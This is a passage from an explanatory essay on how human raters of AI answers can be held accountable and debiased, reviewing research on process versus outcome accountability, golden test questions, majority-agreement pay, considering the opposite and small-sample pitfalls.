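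But a language model, not the raters, wrote these explanations. The model received the question, the two answers and the result, and then explained why the winner had won. Its explanation can point out features that the label doesn't record, which may be why the method works. However, the model has no access to the rater's reasoning, and if the rater chose the wrong answer, the model will probably still give reasons for that answer, as Johansson's participants did for faces they hadn't chosen.

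A rater's written explanation could be wrong about her own reasons or about the answers, and the harm would differ. She might choose the answer with the correct dose because she liked its tone, then write that the dose decided it. A system that learned from her note would learn a better rule than the one she used, because the note is still true of the answers. But if she wrote that a confident answer was accurate when it wasn't, the system would learn something false about accuracy, and a note admitting that she liked the tone would have done less harm.

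## Answering for the procedure or for the result

Process accountability requires people to justify how they reached a judgment, whatever its result, while outcome accountability assesses them on whether the judgment proved right, whatever the method. A programme can read its raters' notes to check how they reached their choices, or it can check only whether the choices were right. A doctor who orders all the recommended tests and still misses a rare disease does well under process accountability and badly under outcome accountability.

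Most psychologists who compared process and outcome accountability in the laboratory came to prefer process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews their reasons. People who answer for results may worry about things they can't control, and the stress may make their thinking rigid. Outcome accountability also motivates people to be right without telling them how. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who published an influential comparison in 1996, likened it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

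### Money already spent

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent a lot on it. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of stopping this. People who had to answer for their decision process committed fewer additional resources to a failing course of action than people who had to answer for the outcome.

A plausible explanation is that the two groups had different reasons to stop. Suppose that spending another $1 million would give a failing project a one-in-ten chance of earning $4 million. On average, spending the money would lose $600,000. But if a manager's bosses judge her only on whether the project succeeds, she is certain to fail if she stops and has a 10% chance of success if she continues. A manager who answers for her reasoning can stop and show her bosses the calculation. Consistent with this explanation,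 Simonson and Staw also found that making negative outcomes less threatening was one of the most effective strategies.

The result has not held up well. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could but did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger accountability instruction. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their paper as the only attempt to repeat the 1992 study and marks it as failed. Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people put less into a losing course of action when they knew beforehand that they would answer to an audience whose views they did not know. This supports one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions,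 but it is only indirect evidence on the choice between process and outcome accountability.

### Using more of the information

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge the attitudes of others and to give probabilities. Process accountability made these probabilities better calibrated, meaning that events people called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. It also led people to use more of the available information, whether or not it was relevant. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students, who also expected questions about how they had formed their impressions, likewise used more of what they were given, including Robert's tennis and dating history. Process accountability can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much of the available information is relevant.

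It is less clear whether people under process accountability look for more information. Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference between process and outcome accountability in how much information people acquired. In a later study of investment decisions, Dalla Via and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found more searching under process accountability.

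De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked whether the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In three studies, people estimated a value from several cues. Each cue added a fixed amount to the answer in the simpler, elemental tasks, while in the configural tasks the effect of one cue depended on another. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks, but this advantage did not extend to the configural ones.

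The proposed explanation is based on the same two strategies as the study of poisonous bugs, adding up the features or remembering similar cases. Under this explanation, process accountability improves adding, which works only when each feature contributes separately to the right answer, but doesn't improve judgments from memory. In two of the three studies, the effects also depended on people's analytical intelligence and thinking style, so an average could hide raters whom process accountability didn't help at all.

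The distinction could matter for raters. Suppose one answer scores 2 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for clarity, and another scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for clarity. If the rater adds the scores, the clear answer wins by 12 to 11. But if clarity is valuable only to the extent that the answer is accurate, multiplying makes more sense, and the accurate answer wins by 24 to 20. A rater who has to explain her procedure may find it natural to consider each merit separately and add the scores, which is the wrong procedure here.

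Even on simple tasks, the evidence that process accountability helps is mixed. In the experiment on bugs whose features added together, Hoffmann and colleagues found no improvement when people had to explain their estimates, although all the participants already had a strong reason to be right. The finding for configural tasks is also easy to overstate. Patil and colleagues report that de Langhe's team found outcome accountability improved performance on these tasks, but in their own summary de Langhe and colleagues claim only that process accountability lost its advantage.

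Patil and colleagues' general criticism of the laboratory comparisons is more convincing. In most of them, people under process accountability didn't know which procedures their evaluators would consider good, so they had to think carefully about what they could defend. People under outcome accountability, by contrast, often knew the standard the experimenters would use to judge them. Real organisations usually have rules about procedure, which employees can satisfy without much thought.

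The two groups may also have felt differently about the experimenters. Someone who expects an interview about her reasoning may feel that the researchers value her views, whereas someone who expects only a bonus for the right answer may not. Patil and colleagues note that small changes in wording, such as "you will be required to explain" instead of "we ask that you explain", can turn a request into a demand. Politer treatment could therefore explain part of any apparent advantage of process accountability.

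Sluga adds that researchers have rarely checked the stress explanation. The one study he knows of that measured stress, *Effects of process and outcome accountability on idea generation* by Häusser, Frisch and colleagues, found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. In this experiment, 147 people came up with ideas for a new product. Outcome accountability reduced the number of ideas, and process accountability made people spend longer producing them.

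### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a much longer one, run as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could give probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could update their forecasts until the question closed.

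All of them first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened in the past. The researchers then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone (207 under process, 215 under outcome and 212 under hybrid), and the rest worked in teams.

The outcome group knew that only accuracy would count. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecast of 75% that an event will happen and 25% that it won't scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2.

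The process group received a score out of 100. Half of it came from how often people did four things that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years: updating forecasts, including links in written justifications, clicking on news stories, and writing comments for others to read. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the justifications were and how well they applied the course. On average, about 11 people rated each one. The hybrid group was equally accountable for accuracy and process.

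The table shows how well each group's average forecast did. The middle column gives the Brier score as the probability a forecaster would have to put on the right answer to every two-option question to get the same score. The last column shows how often people who read a justification changed their own forecasts.

| | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer | Readings that changed a forecast |
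|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |

The outcome group did best, by a modest margin. Its individual members were only slightly more accurate than those in the process group, and the difference was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. The two groups did about equally well on questions that opened early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for results are freer to experiment and learn what works, while people who answer for procedure tend to keep to the guidelines.

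The process group's justifications persuaded more readers, but each changed forecast improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. Readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time. Process accountability therefore helped the group share what it knew, even though it did less to improve the forecasters' own accuracy.

Forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate in all three groups. The process group had the strongest reason to use them but was the least accurate. Perhaps good forecasters look things up and update often because they want to be right, and paying other people to do the same doesn't give them that motive.

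Members of the outcome group also got an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Members of the process group learned how events had turned out, but didn't get their accuracy scores until the season was over. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from knowing how well it was doing. Higher retention may also have helped. Among people working alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group.

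Chang and colleagues also report a large benefit from accountability of any kind. In a separate comparison, a group with no accountability scored 0.411 and one with outcome accountability scored 0.282. They caution that these groups were not well matched because the unaccountable group had no training, though training made no detectable difference among outcome-accountable forecasters.

### Adding the experiments together

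Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments from seven papers, including one by de Langhe's team and the tournament. The overall difference favoured outcome accountability by 0.09 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favour of process accountability, so neither had a reliable advantage.

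They then divided the tasks by complexity. Outcome accountability did better on the six complex tasks (−0.48), and process accountability did much better on the three simple ones (0.96). They attribute this to the mental effort of answering for one's procedure, which people can spare on a simple task but not on a difficult one.

If this were true, a rating programme could choose a regime by looking at the task. But the paper has serious problems, starting with the number of participants. Sharon and colleagues give a total of 1,080, but the group sizes in their table add up to 1,362. The row for the second of two experiments by Davis and colleagues has the same numbers as the tournament (207 and 215), which looks like a copying error. If that row should match the first Davis experiment, which had 90 people, the total falls to 1,030, which is 50 below the stated figure. The row for an experiment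 on job interviews lists 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability, which would leave nothing to compare. The table also swaps the sizes of the tournament's two groups.

These may be mistakes in the table and not in the analysis. A confidence interval of 0.12 on either side is what one would expect from about 1,080 people if the experiments differed only by chance. But Sharon and colleagues estimate that 96% of the variation between the experiments reflects real differences. The figure is 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones. A rough calculation that allows for these differences widens the overall interval to around 0.6 on either side. By the same calculation, the advantage of outcome accountability on complex tasks may not be distinguishable from zero.

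The division of tasks into simple and complex is also shaky. Two doctoral students with expertise in nursing scored each task from 0 to 3 on three kinds of complexity. No task scored above 1 on any of them, and a total of 2 out of 9 was enough to count as complex. The simplest task, with a total of 0, was thinking up ideas for a product. Because only three tasks counted as simple, moving the interview experiment or the product task to the other group could change the result a good deal.

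More than half of the people in the complex group probably came from the tournament, where the regimes also differed in feedback. Sharon and colleagues acknowledge that the studies were few, of moderate quality and very different from one another, and they had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because the published paper lacked the figures they needed. Their analysis is good evidence that neither regime is always better, but weak evidence that complexity determines which one is better. It can't show whether either is better than no accountability, because they compared the two regimes only with each other.

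### Test questions with known answers

Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but when a rater compares two replies to someone whose father has just died, no later event will show which was better. To hold raters accountable for outcomes, a programme therefore needs some questions with known right answers.

Companies usually check raters' results by mixing test items, often called gold or golden questions, into the ordinary work. Each is a pair of answers where the company already knows which is better, and the raters don't know which pairs are tests. Suppose a rater judges 400 pairs a week, including 20 tests, and gets a bonus for judging at least 17 of the tests correctly. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time will earn the bonus in about 87% of weeks, and a careless one who is right 80% of the time will earn it in about 41%.

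With a bonus of $50, becoming careful raises a rater's expected bonus by about $23 a week. If it takes two more hours of unpaid reading, many raters won't bother. With 100 tests and a pass mark of 85, a careful rater passes about 96% of the time and a careless one about 13%, so the gain rises to about $42. To run that many tests, the programme has to use a quarter of its ratings on questions it has already answered.

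In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Shang Liu and colleagues analysed this kind of arrangement for people who label preference data. In their model, an employer can check only a sample of the work, and the worker decides how much effort to make. She gets a bonus if her estimated quality on the sample passes a statistical test. They conclude that the golden questions used for checking should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary questions. Liu and co-authors argue in a related 2025 paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, that a company needs both a way to assess quality and a suitable payment scheme.

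Both conditions are sensible, but requiring certainty about the answer often favors the easiest pairs, which a rater can get right by paying attention. Close pairs are the hardest to turn into tests, and Wu found that wrong labels do the most damage there. A bonus for passing easy tests mostly rewards attention and does little to improve judgment.

Test items can also reward a bias. Suppose that the better answer is the longer one in 90 of 100 test pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will score 90% and collect the bonus. The programme can catch her only if it includes enough pairs in which the better answer is shorter, such as the curt warning about warfarin and ibuprofen. If half of the pairs are like this, her score falls to 50%. The programme's designers therefore have to decide which biases to test for before they write the items.

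A programme could choose some of each rater's ordinary pairs at random after she has judged them and have experts study these thoroughly, instead of writing tests beforehand. She couldn't recognise the tests while judging, because they wouldn't have been chosen yet, and the sample would include hard pairs. This would take a lot of expert time. Checking 20 pairs a week at half an hour each takes 10 hours per rater. The method also works only for questions that an expert can settle with more time, and the experts need to be free of the error the programme is looking for.

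Raters may also need to see their results. The forecasters who improved under outcome accountability received regular scores for ten months. A programme that keeps its test items secret so it can reuse them will motivate raters without showing them their mistakes.

### When agreement stands in for truth

Known answers are hard to get, so a project may treat the majority's choice as correct and reward raters who match it. If five raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time, so it is a better guide than any one of them.

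Paying raters to match the majority stops working when they share a bias. In the Linda problem, suppose that 60% of raters prefer the vivid answer, that she is a feminist bank teller, to the plain answer, that she is a bank teller. The majority of five raters will then choose the vivid answer 68% of the time. A rater who knows that the plain answer is right, and who earns 10 cents for matching that majority, can expect about 3 cents for choosing it and 7 cents for choosing the vivid one. If enough raters switch for the money that 70% choose the vivid answer, the majority will choose it 84% of the time, and she can expect less than 2 cents for the plain answer.

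A rater paid for agreement has, in effect, a known audience to conform to. The payment scheme therefore gives all raters a reason to imitate a bias that some of them had. Agreement then goes up, which makes the labels look better.

Paying raters for agreement also penalises them on questions where reasonable people differ. Some of the annotators who disagreed with the majority in Bansal and colleagues' work were probably careless, but others may have had a good reason that the majority missed, and neither group would earn a payment for agreement.

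### What a reviewer can check without an answer

Process review is the main alternative when nobody knows which answer is better. A reviewer can't say whether a rater chose the kinder of two replies to the bereaved user, but can check whether she read both to the end. If she wrote that one reply ignored the user's question about the funeral, the reviewer can read the reply to see if it did. The software will have a record if she opened the source that an answer cites. The reviewer can also check whether she criticised one answer for vagueness and overlooked the same fault in the other.

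Showing a rater the same pair again a few weeks later, in the opposite order, is another check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A rater who judges independently each time and is right 90% of the time will repeat her choice on about 82% of pairs, and one who is right 60% of the time will repeat it on about 52%. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice. The check detects carelessness and a habit of preferring whichever answer comes first, but it misses any bias that leads to the same choice both times.

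The forecasting tournament gives a reason to be careful about which behaviours to reward. The four behaviours in the process score had predicted accuracy for three years, but rewarding them did not produce the most accurate forecasters. Chang and colleagues told participants in general terms how they would calculate the score, but not the exact behaviours or formulas. If a rating programme pays people to open sources, they will probably open many but may not read them. A requirement to paste in the sentence that contradicts the answer is harder to meet without reading, though it doesn't help when neither answer contains an error.

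Programmes can combine process and outcome accountability. Individually, the hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as the outcome group, and their justifications were almost as persuasive as those of the process group. However, Chang and colleagues tested only an equal split between accuracy and process, and every question in the tournament eventually had an answer. A rating programme could also combine the two within a single pair of replies. If a user asks how to tell an employee that he is losing his job, raters could answer for their procedure when they compare tone, because nobody can prove which reply's tone is better. They could answer for the result when they compare the notice periods, which a reviewer can look up.

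## Considering the opposite

Accountability motivates people to think carefully but leaves them to decide what to think about. Considering the opposite directs their attention to how they could be wrong.

### Reading evidence as if it had come out the other way

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better done. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that graduate students in the sciences also gave higher marks to research reports that agreed with their beliefs, as did practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy.

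Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that people make errors like this because they don't consider possibilities at odds with what they believe, a failing Francis Bacon had noticed centuries before. If so, getting people to consider those possibilities should reduce the error. Lord and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 150 participants in total.

One experiment re-examined biased reading of evidence on social issues. Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

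The other experiment was about how people test an impression of somebody's personality. Someone who has heard that a stranger is outgoing tends to ask questions such as how he would liven up a party. Even a shy person's answer to that will make him sound outgoing. A better test would include questions that let a shy person sound shy.

Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than an instruction to be fair did. This also helps to rule out that participants were just trying to please the experimenters, because an instruction to be unbiased makes it more obvious what the experimenters want. But the experiments averaged 75 people each, divided among several conditions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

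### Why "be fair" may not help

People who judge a study unfairly usually think they are being fair. The study they dislike seems to have real flaws, and it often does. Telling them to be unbiased may only make them try harder at what they were already doing, because they can't see their error. Asking whether the same flaws would have bothered them if the result had been different gives them a second judgment to compare with the first.

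Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) argue in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* that to adjust a judgment correctly for a bias, people have to know that something is influencing them, in which direction and by how much. Someone who looks for opposing reasons doesn't need to estimate the size of the bias.

Specific procedures also reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it, more than exhortation does. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias had reduced it, but that having them write briefly how they would have explained an outcome that did not happen had reduced it greatly. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review, also concludes that considering alternative causes can help.

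### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat and colleagues wanted to know why people are overconfident. In earlier studies, people who said they were absolutely certain of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time. One possible explanation was that people choose an answer and then think mainly of evidence for it.

In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. They answered the first set normally. For the second set, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option before choosing, spending about three minutes on each question. Their probabilities then matched their accuracy much better. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at least 90% certain.

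The second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which kind of reason had improved calibration. Everyone answered 30 questions normally and then 30 more with written reasons. After choosing each answer, one group wrote the best reason supporting it, another wrote the best reason against it, and the rest wrote one of each. Only the group that wrote opposing reasons alone became significantly better calibrated. Writing supporting reasons alone had no significant effect, presumably because people were already thinking of them.

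This result also suggests that effort alone doesn't explain the improvement, since writing a supporting reason takes effort too. Writing both kinds of reason took the most effort but helped only slightly. Koriat and colleagues noticed that people who wrote both often gave weak opposing reasons, because they merely qualified the supporting reason they had just written. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each option before choosing, and they didn't improve.

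Some people found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people asked to give only opposing reasons, 11 wrote mostly or only supporting ones. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant with them included.

Considering the opposite mainly made people's confidence more realistic and only slightly increased the number of answers they got right. This seriously limits its use in a rating programme, because a rater who becomes less sure of a wrong choice but doesn't change it produces the same label as before.

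Considering the opposite can also lead raters to abandon a right answer. Suppose a rater's first choice is right on 80 of 100 pairs. If considering the opposite makes her switch on 30% of her wrong choices and 10% of her right ones, she corrects 6 errors and makes 8 new ones, so her score falls to 78. At this level of accuracy, the exercise helps only if she is more than four times as likely to switch when she is wrong as when she is right.

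### Arguing against a number

Anchoring on a number seen earlier is hard to reduce. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, earlier researchers had tried offering a prize for accuracy and warning people about the effect and its direction, but neither worked.

One study tested considering the opposite on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel and asked whether a dent was worth fixing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000, and asked whether this was too high or too low. He also told half of the experts that a friend thought the 2,800 price too low or the 5,000 price too high, and asked what argued against the price. He then asked all the experts for their own estimates. The table shows the average estimates in marks.

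| Price the experimenter mentioned | No arguments | Arguments against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving arguments against the price reduced its influence by about two thirds. The participants were experienced and had the car in front of them, so the result is more relevant to trained raters than most student experiments.

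But the experts who were asked for arguments also heard that a friend thought the price was too high or too low, which could have moved their estimates even if they had thought of no arguments. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that experts who gave more arguments against the high price also gave lower estimates, but that correlation was modest (−0.39) and did not appear for the low price.

It is also unclear whether the arguments made the experts more accurate. An independent valuer had said that the owner could sell the car to a dealer for 3,300 marks or buy it from one for 4,500. Both groups improved when measured against the 3,300 figure, but the group that heard the high price became less accurate when measured against the 4,500 figure.

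The follow-up, with 31 students, helps explain how the technique works. Students estimated the chances of two political events, such as Helmut Kohl winning the next German election, after comparing them with 20% or 80%, numbers they believed came from something like a wheel of fortune. Some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Students who argued against the event gave lower estimates, and students who argued for it gave higher ones, whichever number they had seen. Seeing the higher number still raised estimates in every group.

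The arguments pushed estimates in whichever direction the students argued, but the number still had an influence. When students argued away from the number, the two influences partly cancelled out. Considering the opposite would therefore also push someone who had made no error away from the right answer.

### Does it have to be the opposite?

Many judgments have more than two possible answers. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested whether people have to consider the exact opposite of their first idea or whether any plausible alternative is enough.

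The researchers gave students information about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Both firefighters had given two risky and two cautious answers to questions about taking risks, so the information showed no connection between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained one of these possibilities and then a different one. The 307 students with usable answers then rated the real relationship between risk-taking and success from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant none.

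Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.24. Explaining a single relationship shifted the average towards it, to 5.87 for a negative relationship and 10.12 for a positive one. After two explanations, the averages for all six combinations were between 8.24 and 8.93, and they did not differ significantly from one another or from the average for students who explained nothing. Explaining why there might be no relationship countered the effect of the first explanation as well as explaining the opposite relationship did.

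Hirt and Markman considered whether students were just averaging their two explanations. If they were, students who explained a negative relationship and no relationship should have given lower ratings than students who explained a positive one and no relationship, but they didn't. Students who wrote two explanations were also about as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. This suggests that writing a second explanation reminds people the question is open and leads them to think of other possibilities. In a later study, the technique's effect depended on whether people found the alternative plausible.

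However, writing a second explanation only brought students' estimates back to about the level of those who wrote none. Students who explained nothing estimated a correlation of 0.32 between risk-taking and success, although the information they had read showed none. Those who wrote two explanations gave estimates between 0.26 and 0.33. Thinking of alternatives removed the bias that the experiment had created, but not the belief the students seem to have brought with them. A rater's preference for long answers is probably more like that existing belief.

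### When objections are hard to find

Even if asking for one opposing reason reduces bias, asking for ten can increase it, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found for hindsight bias in *When Debiasing Backfires*.

The participants, 56 students in the first experiment and 79 in the second, read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the war could have turned out differently, and judged how likely each side had been to win. A comparison group did not learn who had won. The table shows the average probability participants gave to the outcome they had read about. For the first experiment, this is 100% minus the probability they gave to the other side winning.

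| | Did not learn the outcome | Learned it, listed nothing | Listed 2 alternatives | Listed 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45% | not tested | 55% | 76% |
| Experiment 2 | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

In the second experiment, students who knew the outcome rated it 10 percentage points more probable than those who didn't. Students who also tried to list ten alternatives rated it another 10 points higher, even though they had more arguments against it than anyone else.

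Sanna and colleagues think that when people struggle to think of a seventh way the Gurkhas could have won, they take the difficulty as a sign that there aren't many. Students rated listing ten alternatives as much harder than listing two (a median of 6 against 3 on a seven-point scale). The harder they found it, the more probable they thought the real outcome had been (a correlation of 0.78).

The ten-item lists may have contained worse arguments, but two other studies make that less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives also found the known outcome more likely than people who did not. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people who tried to list 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently showed more hindsight bias,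 except when they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, in which case the bias tended to shrink.

The table also gives little support for listing two alternatives. In the second experiment, students who listed two gave 54% and those who listed none gave 58%, a difference that was not significant. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that asking for too many objections is harmful than that asking for a few helps.

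Asking people for every reason they can find doesn't always backfire. When Koriat and colleagues did this, calibration improved, but they set no quota, and people gave an average of about three reasons per question. A form with ten empty boxes would be more likely to make a rater feel that she was struggling.

### How well it works elsewhere

The most discouraging result comes from people predicting how their own work will turn out. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the least they would count as a win and estimate how likely they were to achieve it. First, 212 of them had to give reasons why they might fail.

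Average confidence was 64.3% both among lawyers who gave reasons and among those who did not, and about 57% of the lawyers achieved their goal. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers suggests that giving reasons could have lowered average confidence by about four points at most, too little to remove the overconfidence. Giving reasons did seem to help lawyers who put their chances below 45%, who were otherwise too pessimistic, but this effect was not predicted and few lawyers were in that range.

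Perhaps the lawyers had already thought of these reasons, since considering their opponents' arguments is part of their job. Writing one down would then have helped them as little as writing a supporting reason helped Koriat's volunteers. They may also have considered the wrong kinds of reasons. Only about 3% of those who gave a reason put a lawyer's own skill, preparation or experience first, and 18 lawyers declined to give any reason.

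Practice may help more than a single prompt. Sellier and colleagues (2019) studied training games in which players practised on several kinds of bias and received personal feedback. People who had played the games made better decisions in a later case exercise, apparently because they were less inclined to look only for evidence that confirmed their first hypothesis. The games combined several measures, so it is unclear how much considering the opposite contributed.

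These results are hard to summarise as one average effect because the experiments measured confidence, car prices and beliefs about firefighters, and a longer list could even reverse the effect. Hirt and Markman, and Mussweiler and colleagues, extended the idea to new tasks, which is encouraging, but they did not repeat the 1984 experiments with more people. Estimating the effect on raters would require tasks in which people choose between two texts and researchers know which is better.

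### Objections from somebody else

Someone who can't think of an objection could hear one from another person. A group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the view that most members favour. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of experiments on business decisions and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation.

A devil's advocate may be less useful than someone who really disagrees. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate in one of three ways. The sincere dissenters stimulated their groups' thinking more than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. In related work, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for their original view.

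A likely reason is that people can dismiss arguments from someone who is only playing a part, whereas a sincere dissenter makes them wonder what she has noticed. But sincere dissenters can be wrong, and people who think of more ideas don't necessarily choose the right answer.

Raters who consider the opposite act as their own devil's advocates. They know they are playing a part, and they can use only the arguments they know. Raters often disagree about the same pair, so a programme could instead show a rater the reason given by a colleague who voted the other way. That dissent would be sincere, but seeing it would make their votes less independent. An AI system could also write the opposing argument, but that would introduce the system's own errors.

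### An illustration: a prompt for raters

The following prompt is hypothetical but uses the findings above.

1. Which answer do you prefer at the moment? Nobody will review this choice.
2. Imagine that a specialist has found the other answer to be better. What is the most likely reason? Copy the sentence that it concerns. One reason is enough.
3. What could you check to find out whether this reason is correct? Check it if you can.
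4. Now vote. You may keep your choice or change it.

*If you can't think of a reason, that may be because you don't know the subject. It doesn't mean that your preferred answer is right.*

Keeping the first choice private should reduce the pressure to defend it. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, that pressure made people's thinking simpler. Asking for one reason avoids the difficulty of long lists, and the note at the end gives raters who struggle another explanation for their trouble. Step 3 includes a check because an objection is only a possibility. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe John Platt's similar advice to scientists, which was to think of plausible alternatives and then gather evidence that distinguishes between them.

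Suppose a user asks how much they will save if a shop takes 30% off a coat and then another 20% off at the till. A friendly answer wrongly says 50%, and a brief one correctly says 44%. A rater who prefers the friendly answer knows enough to find the mistake but hasn't looked for it. At step 2, she wonders whether the second discount applies to the reduced price. At step 3, she tests this on a £100 coat. The price falls to £70 and then to £56, a saving of 44%, so she changes her vote.

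Suppose a user asks how his website should store passwords. One answer recommends a method called MD5 and explains each step clearly. The other recommends bcrypt in two sentences. Both methods turn a password into a scrambled code, so a thief who steals the database has to guess passwords and compare the codes. The second answer is better because bcrypt is deliberately slow, while MD5 is so fast that the thief can try billions of guesses a second.

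A rater who knows nothing about password hashing and prefers the first answer gets stuck at step 2. She can't object that MD5 is too fast, because she doesn't know that speed matters. She may instead write that the explanation is a bit long, decide that this is a minor fault, and vote for the wrong answer with more confidence than before. Step 3 doesn't help, because she has nothing relevant to check.

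A rater who knows a little could do worse. Suppose she correctly prefers the bcrypt answer. In step 2 she writes that bcrypt might be slow, and in step 3 she looks it up and finds that it is. If she doesn't know why it is slow, she will probably switch to the MD5 answer.

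## How well the findings hold up outside small student experiments

Many of the experiments described so far tested students in a single session, and some compared only a few dozen people. Small groups make real effects harder to detect and make the effects that get published look larger than they are.

### What 20 people against 20 can show

Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment had 160 students, but the evidence that accountability made dilution worse comes mainly from the 40 who read irrelevant details, 20 of them accountable and 20 not.

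An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With 20 people in each group, an experiment reaches 80% only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, enough for about 82% of one group to score above the other group's average. Few psychological interventions have effects that large.

The accountable students differed from the others by about 0.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 1.4), judging by the correlation that Tetlock and Boettger report for Robert. Accountability may therefore have made dilution slightly worse or much worse. The result for David was similar but came from the same students, so it doesn't add a second sample. The claim that accountability matters more when irrelevant details are present than when they aren't is even harder to test, because it compares two differences.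 With groups of 20, the experiment had 80% power only for an effect of about 1.25 standard deviations or larger.

Small samples also inflate published results. With 20 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, an experiment can reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. Journals tend to prefer significant results (publication bias), so the exaggerated results are the ones people read.

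The table shows how much this matters if the true effect is 0.26 standard deviations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases among students* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reports this as the average effect of training meant to reduce biases. The other figures are calculated from standard formulas.

| People per group | Smallest effect with 80% power | Chance of a significant result | Average effect in significant results |
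|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 12% | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 45% | 0.4 |
| 210 | 0.27 | 76% | 0.3 |

If ten teams tested for a small effect with 20 people per group, only about one would get a significant result, and that team would probably report an effect three times its true size. The groups of forecasters who worked alone in the ten-month tournament were larger, which is one reason to trust the tournament's modest differences more than the large ones in smaller experiments.

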